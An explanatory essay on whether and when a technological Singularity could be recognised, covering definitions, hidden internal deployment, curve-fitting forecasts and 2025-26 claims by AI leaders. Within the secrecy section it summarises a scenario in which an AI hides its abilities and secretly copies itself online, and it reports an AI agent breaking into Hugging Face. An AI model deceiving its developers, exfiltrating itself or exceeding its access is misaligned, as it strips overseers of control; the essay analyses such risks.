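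A takeoff could also leave most people out without being local. In Yudkowsky's global version, many AI projects trade ideas and none gets far ahead. But human brains can't install a new algorithm, so people would be left behind, like the inhabitants of a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment.

In 1998 Anders Sandberg asked how small a group could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, so a project needs experts from more and more fields, and a small group has to grow to include them. He guessed that the minimum was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

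AI might satisfy Sandberg's condition with very few people, because copies of one system could do the specialists' jobs. A company might then have the expertise of a small nation in one data centre, but it would still depend on others for chips. Forethought expects an explosion in software alone to concentrate power among whoever owns the chips and algorithms. If the explosion also needed better chips, it would probably involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms are part of the chip supply chain, and it would be much harder to hide.

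### One week, four endings

Suppose that on a Monday morning, a system inside one laboratory is about as good as the best human researchers. It improves itself, each version designs the next, and by the following Monday it is a superintelligence. Only a few employees know. The story could then continue in four ways:

- The system stops. Its alarmed engineers switch it off and erase it.
- It stays hidden. It goes on running, but the company tells nobody and lets none of its work leave the building.
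- It does narrow work. The company uses it only to design better batteries and credits its human engineers.
- It transforms the world later. The company locks it away for ten years and then releases it. Within two years it has remade the economy and most people's daily lives.

A week is probably too short for such a takeoff. Forethought estimates that near the theoretical limits, effective computing power might double about once a day, a hundred times as fast as in recent years. At that rate, it would grow 128-fold in a week, which on Forethought's figures is only about 70% of a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. To reach superintelligence in that time, the system would have to start very close to it or find some much faster route. But the question of definition would be the same if the takeoff lasted three months.

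| What happens afterwards | Process | Prediction | Growth | Historical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stops | Yes | No | No | No |
| It stays hidden | Yes | Doubtful | No | Not yet |
| It does narrow work | Yes | Only for batteries | Probably not | Probably not |
| It transforms the world later | Yes, during the week | Yes, from the release | Yes, from the release | Yes, from the release |

The process column is based on Chalmers and on Yudkowsky's writing from 1998, which define the Singularity by an intelligence explosion or runaway feedback. Both occurred during the week, so the event meets these definitions whatever the company does afterwards.

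The prediction criterion is harder to apply. Vinge's test is whether progress becomes less understandable. If the engineers erase the system, it brings no progress, and the future is about as predictable as before. If the system stays hidden, forecasts of prices and elections will keep coming true, but only as long as the company keeps it contained. Everyone has lost a basis for prediction, but only the employees who know about the system realize it. Vinge put a Singularity that is "not recognizable" in the same category as no Singularity at all, but he did this for planning purposes, so it doesn't settle what he would have said about the hidden system.

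Under Hanson's and Nordhaus's economic definitions, only the last ending clearly qualifies. Better batteries would raise output, but probably without a lasting rise in the growth rate. A growth test could also miss the most extreme consequences. In an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5% a year, with no year of unusual growth, until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

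Kurzweil's definition requires a deep and irreversible change in human life, which again happens only after the release. The answer is less clear under Thorstad's definition. If the hidden system could escape and overpower everyone, humanity's fate might already depend mostly on how people dealt with it, even though daily life hadn't changed.

The first week is identical in all four cases, so any difference between the verdicts must come from what people think "Singularity" refers to. If it refers to a process, it happened in all four cases, but if it refers to the consequences, it happened in only one, ten years later. The week fits the popular picture of a discrete event because it is abrupt, local and can be dated, yet in three of the four cases the outside world is much the same afterwards.

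### Process or consequences?

If the erased system counted as a Singularity, a historian who later found the company's records would have to write that the Singularity took place one week in spring and that nothing changed. The word would no longer be about history, which was the subject of Ulam's original remark. It would also add little, because "intelligence explosion" already names the process.

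A defender of the process definition could point to the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Fermi's pile in 1942. Although it was over in half an hour, affected nobody outside the building and stayed secret from the public until August 1945, people rightly regard it as historic. But they do so because of the bombs and power stations that followed. If nobody had ever built another reactor, the reaction would still have happened, but hardly anyone would say that the atomic age began in 1942. The example shows that a process can be real and worth naming before it has effects, but not that it should have the name of the age that follows.

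The machine might also remain important after it was erased, because the engineers would still know that such a system was possible and roughly how they had made it. They might build another, or tell a government. This is a good reason to take the first ending seriously, but it again depends on consequences.

A definition that requires consequences has a problem with the last ending, in which the machine sits in storage for ten years. During that time, whether the Singularity began in the week of the takeoff depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. If a fire destroys the machine in the ninth year, then under this definition no Singularity ever began. Two laboratories could have identical takeoffs, and only the one that avoided a fire would have started a Singularity.

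Later events can determine whether we call a takeoff the Singularity without changing the takeoff itself. Similarly, a traveller who catches a new strain of influenza may start an epidemic or may recover without infecting anyone. Doctors can call it the first infection of the epidemic only after they know what followed, but the infection is the same either way. We can also define the Singularity as the two-year transformation that the takeoff caused, in which case the Singularity's date doesn't depend on anything that happened afterwards.

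Defining the Singularity by its consequences provides no warning. By the time people agree that daily life has changed irreversibly, they may have lost any chance to control the system. A regulator can still watch for an intelligence explosion without waiting to decide whether it is also a Singularity.

The objection does succeed against the version of the consequence view that requires visible effects. Suppose the hidden system began to steer financial markets and elections, and within five years had changed how most people lived. People would notice the changes but might blame politicians or bad luck. It would be strange to say that no Singularity had happened merely because nobody had found the cause. A consequence definition should require large effects, whether or not anyone recognises their cause.

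### How long could outsiders remain unaware?

The four endings are less far-fetched than they would have been in 1998, because companies already use their best systems before anyone else can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) calls this "internal deployment", meaning that only a system's developer can use it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and kept Voice Engine, a speech generator, internal for more than a year. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

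These delays did not hide a takeoff, but a delay of the same length hides more when progress is faster. Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company that holds back its latest work for six months is about 1.7 times ahead of what outsiders can see. In their example of AI speeding up research, efficiency grows ninefold each year, and the hidden gain is threefold. If efficiency doubled every week, six months would hide a gain of about 67 million times. Outsiders used to a six-month lag would not know how much progress had occurred during it.

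Companies may also have growing reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more inside the company than as a product, and releasing it would let competitors use it too. Safe Superintelligence already follows a version of this strategy. It plans to offer superintelligence as its first and only product, so its earlier systems will probably never reach the public.

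An explosion in software would also remove one of the best clues available to outsiders. Governments and researchers can follow AI progress partly through chip purchases and data centre construction, but a company that improved its algorithms on existing chips would need neither. Stix and colleagues warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that such an explosion might produce no warning signs visible to outsiders. The paper is partly an argument for new safeguards, and its scenarios are hypothetical, but this point assumes only that software improvements are enough to cause an explosion.

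The law would not reliably reveal such a takeoff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal deployment, unlike external deployment, does not produce signals that regulators can observe. Many duties begin when a company deploys a system or places it on the market, and it may be unclear whether in-house use counts. Stix and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful after examining over 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than a public release, and some explicitly included internal use. But a legal duty to report a system helps only if the company understands what it has built and reports it truthfully.

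The company itself might not know about the takeoff either. In 2021 Yudkowsky sketched a case in which a laboratory uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments and then lets the next version work on itself. That version realises that it should hide its abilities, secretly copies itself elsewhere on the internet and reaches superintelligence there. He argued that a system able to hide 95% of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything, so the laboratory might see nothing unusual until it was too late. Yudkowsky stressed that this is one scenario among many. It requires a system that is already hostile and very good at deception.

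A sudden takeoff would be hard to keep secret for long, because employees talk, investors want revenue, and spies may learn of it long before the public does, as Soviet agents did with the American atomic bomb project. Even a company that used its system only for narrow work would leave clues, since a small team that solved one hard problem after another would attract attention.

Competition is probably the most important limit on how long a takeoff could stay hidden. Sandberg argued in 1998 that nobody would develop superintelligence in isolation, because there would be earlier research, rival groups and prototypes. If several laboratories are within months of one another, erasing or hiding the first superintelligence works only until the next laboratory succeeds. One company could probably keep a sudden takeoff secret for several months, perhaps for a year or two, but keeping it secret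 for ten years would require every rival to fail, stop or keep the same secret.

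## Could people living through a Singularity tell when it began?

Secrecy could hide the start of a Singularity, but even people with all the relevant facts might be unable to name the day it began.

Whether people could tell depends largely on the speed of the takeoff. Vinge (2005) thought a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning signs, and compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake. People could later date such an event to within a week, provided it had visible effects. In a soft takeoff they would have years to watch, but they might never agree on when it began or ended. In 1998, Vinge had also allowed for a Singularity that nobody recognises.

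Some people think the Singularity has already happened without anyone noticing. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Vinge recalls an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that one version of it had happened centuries ago. In that version, the "Metaman" scenario, people and their machines grow together into a single worldwide organism. Vinge expected it to involve a very "gentle" takeoff, and Sam Altman used the same adjective 27 years after Vinge's post.

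Damien Sullivan, who thought companies might already count as superhuman, gave a fuller argument for an early date. He described the market as an ocean of minds that exchange thoughts through language, writing and prices. Huge structures, such as the organisation that put astronauts on the Moon, form when people need them and dissolve afterwards. Sullivan credited this to language, money, writing and law. But language is tens of thousands of years older than writing, and writing is more than two thousand years older than coins, so his Singularity has no obvious starting date.

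Sullivan expected that linking brains directly would transform individuals but change little above the human level, because firms already combine minds in much the same way. An AI that did things no organisation of people could ever do would count against this view.

### A real change without a first day

A change may have an exact date that nobody knows, such as the day a particular traveller caught influenza, or it may have no exact date.

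Latin turned into French over several centuries. A Roman soldier and a medieval Parisian could not have understood each other, but no generation of parents spoke Latin to children who answered in French. The oldest surviving text in French, the Oaths of Strasbourg, dates from 842, but people had been speaking something like it long before then.

Differences too small to matter individually can add up to a large one, so a real change can happen even if no single day made a difference. Some philosophers believe that every such change still has an exact first day that nobody can discover, but a historian could not use that day to date the change.

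Even when a boundary is blurred, some dates are clearly before or after it. Nobody spoke French in the time of Julius Caesar, and plenty of people did by the year 1000. People living through a soft takeoff might similarly agree that it had not begun in 1990 and had clearly begun by some later year, while disagreeing about the years in between. This uncertain period matters less when the change is fast, because in a takeoff of 100 hours it could hardly last longer than a few days.

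People also tend to feel that they are living at the turning point. If a quantity doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large in five years as it is now, and five years ago it was one thirty-second of its current size. This is true in every year, so growth always looks flat in the past and steep in the future. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes this point in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, and warns that feeling as if we are at a critical moment isn't evidence that we are. He thinks people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight. Hindsight should help people find a date that nobody knew at the time, but only if the change had an exact date.

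### Friday 13 November 2026

Unlike an exponential, a singular curve has a special date. Trying to find that date by fitting a curve to the data can go wrong, as it did with Heinz von Foerster's equation for world population.

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, published a curve fitted to estimates of population over the previous two thousand years. With the constants quoted in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), it is

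N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the population and t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero when t is 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The date passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

The table compares the equation with the years in which the population reached each whole billion. Growth is the average annual rate since the previous row.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth in the equation | Actual growth |
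|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | | |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 | 12% | 1.2% |

Even with complete records, writers give different dates for when the fit failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says the divergence began within a few years of the 1960 paper. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says it became evident from the late 1970s, and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the change around 1993.

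These dates are compatible because they refer to different stages. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, whereas the equation required it to keep rising. By the late 1970s, population was growing more slowly than the equation predicted. But it was already above the forecast by then, so it did not fall below it until the 1990s. The title of a 1987 article listed by Umpleby, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, was accurate, although the feedback that the forecast relied on had been failing for about twenty years.

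The equation failed because people began to have fewer children. It assumed that a larger population always grows proportionally faster, which von Foerster and his colleagues attributed to people's ability to communicate and cooperate. IBTimes UK reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960. The equation had no term for family size, so nobody could have predicted the falling birth rate by studying the curve more closely.

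The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two millennia, and its three authors never expected an infinite number of people. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same kind of curve as an approximation that holds only while the feedback is weak. The approximation therefore fails near the singular date, the period for which people most want to use it.

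The date was also less certain than naming a particular Friday suggests. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) describes how Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 using singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, with only modest changes in the exponent, from 0.88 to 1.14. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well. So even someone who was sure of the type of curve could have been wrong about the date by decades.

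Pedersen has since tried this with AI in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitting hyperbolas to several measures of AI and arriving at a Tuesday in 2034. One measure had only two data points, and because the curve had two adjustable constants besides the date, it fitted them perfectly whatever date he chose. He treats the Tuesday as the point by which the present trend must break, and does not expect anything to become infinite that day.

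### A date with a probability distribution

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of possible dates for the Singularity, rather than a single date like von Foerster's. In its model, AI improves through separate "ideas", each of which multiplies capability by some factor. The wait for each idea is random, like the wait between clicks of a Geiger counter, but the average wait depends on how capable the AI already is.

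The threshold is again r = 1, where r is the returns to research. If r is above 1, the average wait shrinks fast enough to meet Ord's Zeno condition, and an explosion is certain. If r is 1 or less, an explosion is impossible. Randomness therefore affects only the date of an explosion.

Suppose that each idea doubles capability, that the first takes 4.5 months on average, and that each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. The average time until the explosion is then 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. But luck with the first few ideas can change the total a lot, so there is a 5% chance that the explosion comes before 9.7 months and a 5% chance that it comes after 31.9. If progress consists of many small ideas instead, the luck averages out and the range is much narrower.

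Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell this process from steady exponential growth. To make the test as easy as they can, they assume the observer sees every idea as it arrives and knows both the initial rate and exactly how much each idea would speed up the next if an explosion were under way. The observer must have at most a 5% chance of mistaking steady growth for an explosion, and at most a 5% chance of mistaking an explosion for steady growth.

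| Effect of each idea on capability | 90% range for the explosion date (months) | Ideas needed to detect it | Average time of detection (months) | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% rise | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold rise | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer learns what is happening while most of the time remains if ideas are small, but with about eight days left on average if they are tenfold.

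A real observer would do worse. Someone who didn't know the initial rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the speed-up per idea could be arbitrarily small, no test with a fixed number of ideas could reliably detect it. Ideas are also hard to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its AI systems, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. It is unclear how many ideas, as the theoretical model defines them, these manuscripts represent, or how many of those ideas help to build better AI.

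The test also assumes that the acceleration begins with the first idea on record, so it can show whether growth is accelerating but not when the acceleration started. Li and colleagues leave that as an open problem.

In this model, the uncertainty about the remaining time also stays the same proportion of that time as the explosion approaches. If each idea doubles capability, the remaining time is between about 2 and 7 times the current average wait for a doubling, with 90% probability. A government that needed twelve months to prepare, and wanted a 95% chance of being ready, would have to start while the average doubling still took at least 5.6 months. In the example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so even starting on the first day would be too late to have that chance.

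All these figures assume people know the value of r. Li and colleagues also consider a spread of values based on a published estimate, which gives about a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years. The average wait is then infinite, even though the explosion is certain, because values of r just above 1 lead to enormously long waits.

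The paper presents these numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts. It also confirms Ord's point that a fixed delay in the loop prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time, so the model would then have no special date to detect.

### The claims of 2025 and 2026

Several leaders of AI companies have nevertheless said roughly where we are relative to the Singularity. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without human help.

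Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. Shivam reports that in May 2026 Hassabis placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Elon Musk had been saying since January that the Singularity was here, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). He posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July and repeated it about a week later, adding that AI was "already superhuman at many things". His first July post came before Altman's remark that "we are now, like, in the singularity", which came out on 25 July, although some reports present Musk as agreeing with Altman.

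Asked whether he believed the Singularity had arrived, the AI researcher Stuart Russell answered, "No, and nor does Altman." Roman Yampolskiy said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word. In TechCentral (2026), the South African computer scientist Benjamin Rosman said he would not confidently claim that we were already in the Singularity. Nick Bostrom thought it might be impossible to tell.

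Hardly any of them said what would prove them wrong. For each person, the table gives the meaning their words suggest and an observation that would count against the claim if they meant that.

| Claim | What "Singularity" seems to mean | What would show the claim wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2025: the takeoff has started | A long, smooth acceleration, with AI helping to improve AI | Progress slows for years despite continued investment |
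| Altman, 2026: we are in it | AI that can improve itself, as ABC News understood him | AI turns out to have contributed little to the next models |
| Musk: we are in it | AI that is superhuman at many things | Almost nothing |
| Hassabis: we are in the foothills | A much larger change that lies ahead | AI stagnates for decades near its present level |
| Russell: not yet | AI that can do AI research largely by itself | Company records show that it was already doing so |
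| Yampolskiy: not yet | Machines take over science, and people cannot keep up | Machines were already running most research |
| Marcus: not yet | AI that can do anything an expert can, and much more | An existing system matches experts at every task |
| Rosman: probably not yet | AI that improves itself too fast for people to predict, understand or control progress | People had already lost the ability to do so |
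| Bostrom: we may not notice | A point of no return | People reliably identify the crossing as it happens |

Musk's claim is the hardest to refute, because computers have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1940s and at chess since the 1990s. If the Singularity only requires machines to be superhuman at many things, it began whenever "some things" became "many". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who make the related objection that there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb. AI passes people at different tasks in different years, so there may be no date at which it reaches even "human level".

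In his essay, Altman expected systems that can find new insights to arrive in 2026 and robots that can do tasks in the real world in 2027. The first forecast came true, since AI has solved several famous problems in mathematics. But someone who thought the Singularity was decades away could have made the same forecast, so its success is little evidence that a takeoff had started by June 2025.

Russell bases his case on Altman's own timetable. Shivam reports that Altman had recently said AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This suggests that Altman meant something weaker than full self-improvement. But a supervised Claude was already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research by August 2026, and many people would call that a significant fraction, so the phrase is too vague to date anything.

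Yampolskiy's answer also depends on which part of his definition people emphasise. He told Popular Science that once machines take over science and engineering, "the progress is so quick, you can't keep up". He added that experts in his own field no longer know the state of the art. If being unable to keep up were enough, AI researchers would already have reached their Singularity, even though people still write the papers. It is easier to check whether machines do the work, though that change could also happen gradually.

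Marcus comes closest to offering a test. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks for human-level AI. According to Live Science, the tasks include writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. In September 2026 an OpenAI model settled a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, so the scientific part of the list looks much more achievable than it did in July. But Marcus requires AI to match the best experts at all ten tasks, and a Singularity to go well beyond that. He also doubts that there will be a "single magic moment", so he and Altman agree that the change is gradual but disagree about whether it has begun.

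Rosman mainly doubts whether anyone would recognise the threshold. Most of the evidence will at first be inside the companies, so the public will partly depend on what they disclose. The companies can also be slow to notice things. TechCentral reports that when an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did not identify the agent as its own until days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. A gradual change in who does the research would be much harder to spot than a single break-in with detailed computer logs.

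### Crossing a horizon without noticing

Bostrom compared the present to falling into a black hole. As The Week quotes him, a person who crosses the event horizon is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet "everything still seems the same as before". He likened using a current AI system to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Because these systems do not keep learning as they work, he saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in them.

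His comparison differs from the example of Latin and French because a black hole's horizon is an exact boundary, even though the traveller has no way of noticing it. Altman's essay combines the two pictures. It puts humanity "past the event horizon", which suggests an exact point of no return, but also describes the Singularity as happening "bit by bit" along "one smooth curve". A smooth curve can cross a point of no return, but Altman didn't explain what had become irreversible by June 2025.

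In physics, the position of an event horizon also depends on the future. It is the boundary of the region from which light will never escape, and matter that falls in later can move it outwards. So no instrument could locate it exactly using only what has happened so far. A point of no return for AI would be similarly hard to locate, because it depends on whether people could still stop if they tried. Marcus insists that they could, and that greed is the main reason they don't. If governments halted the development of more capable AI in 2028 and the halt lasted, Altman's claim that we had passed the event horizon by June 2025 would turn out to have been false when he made it.
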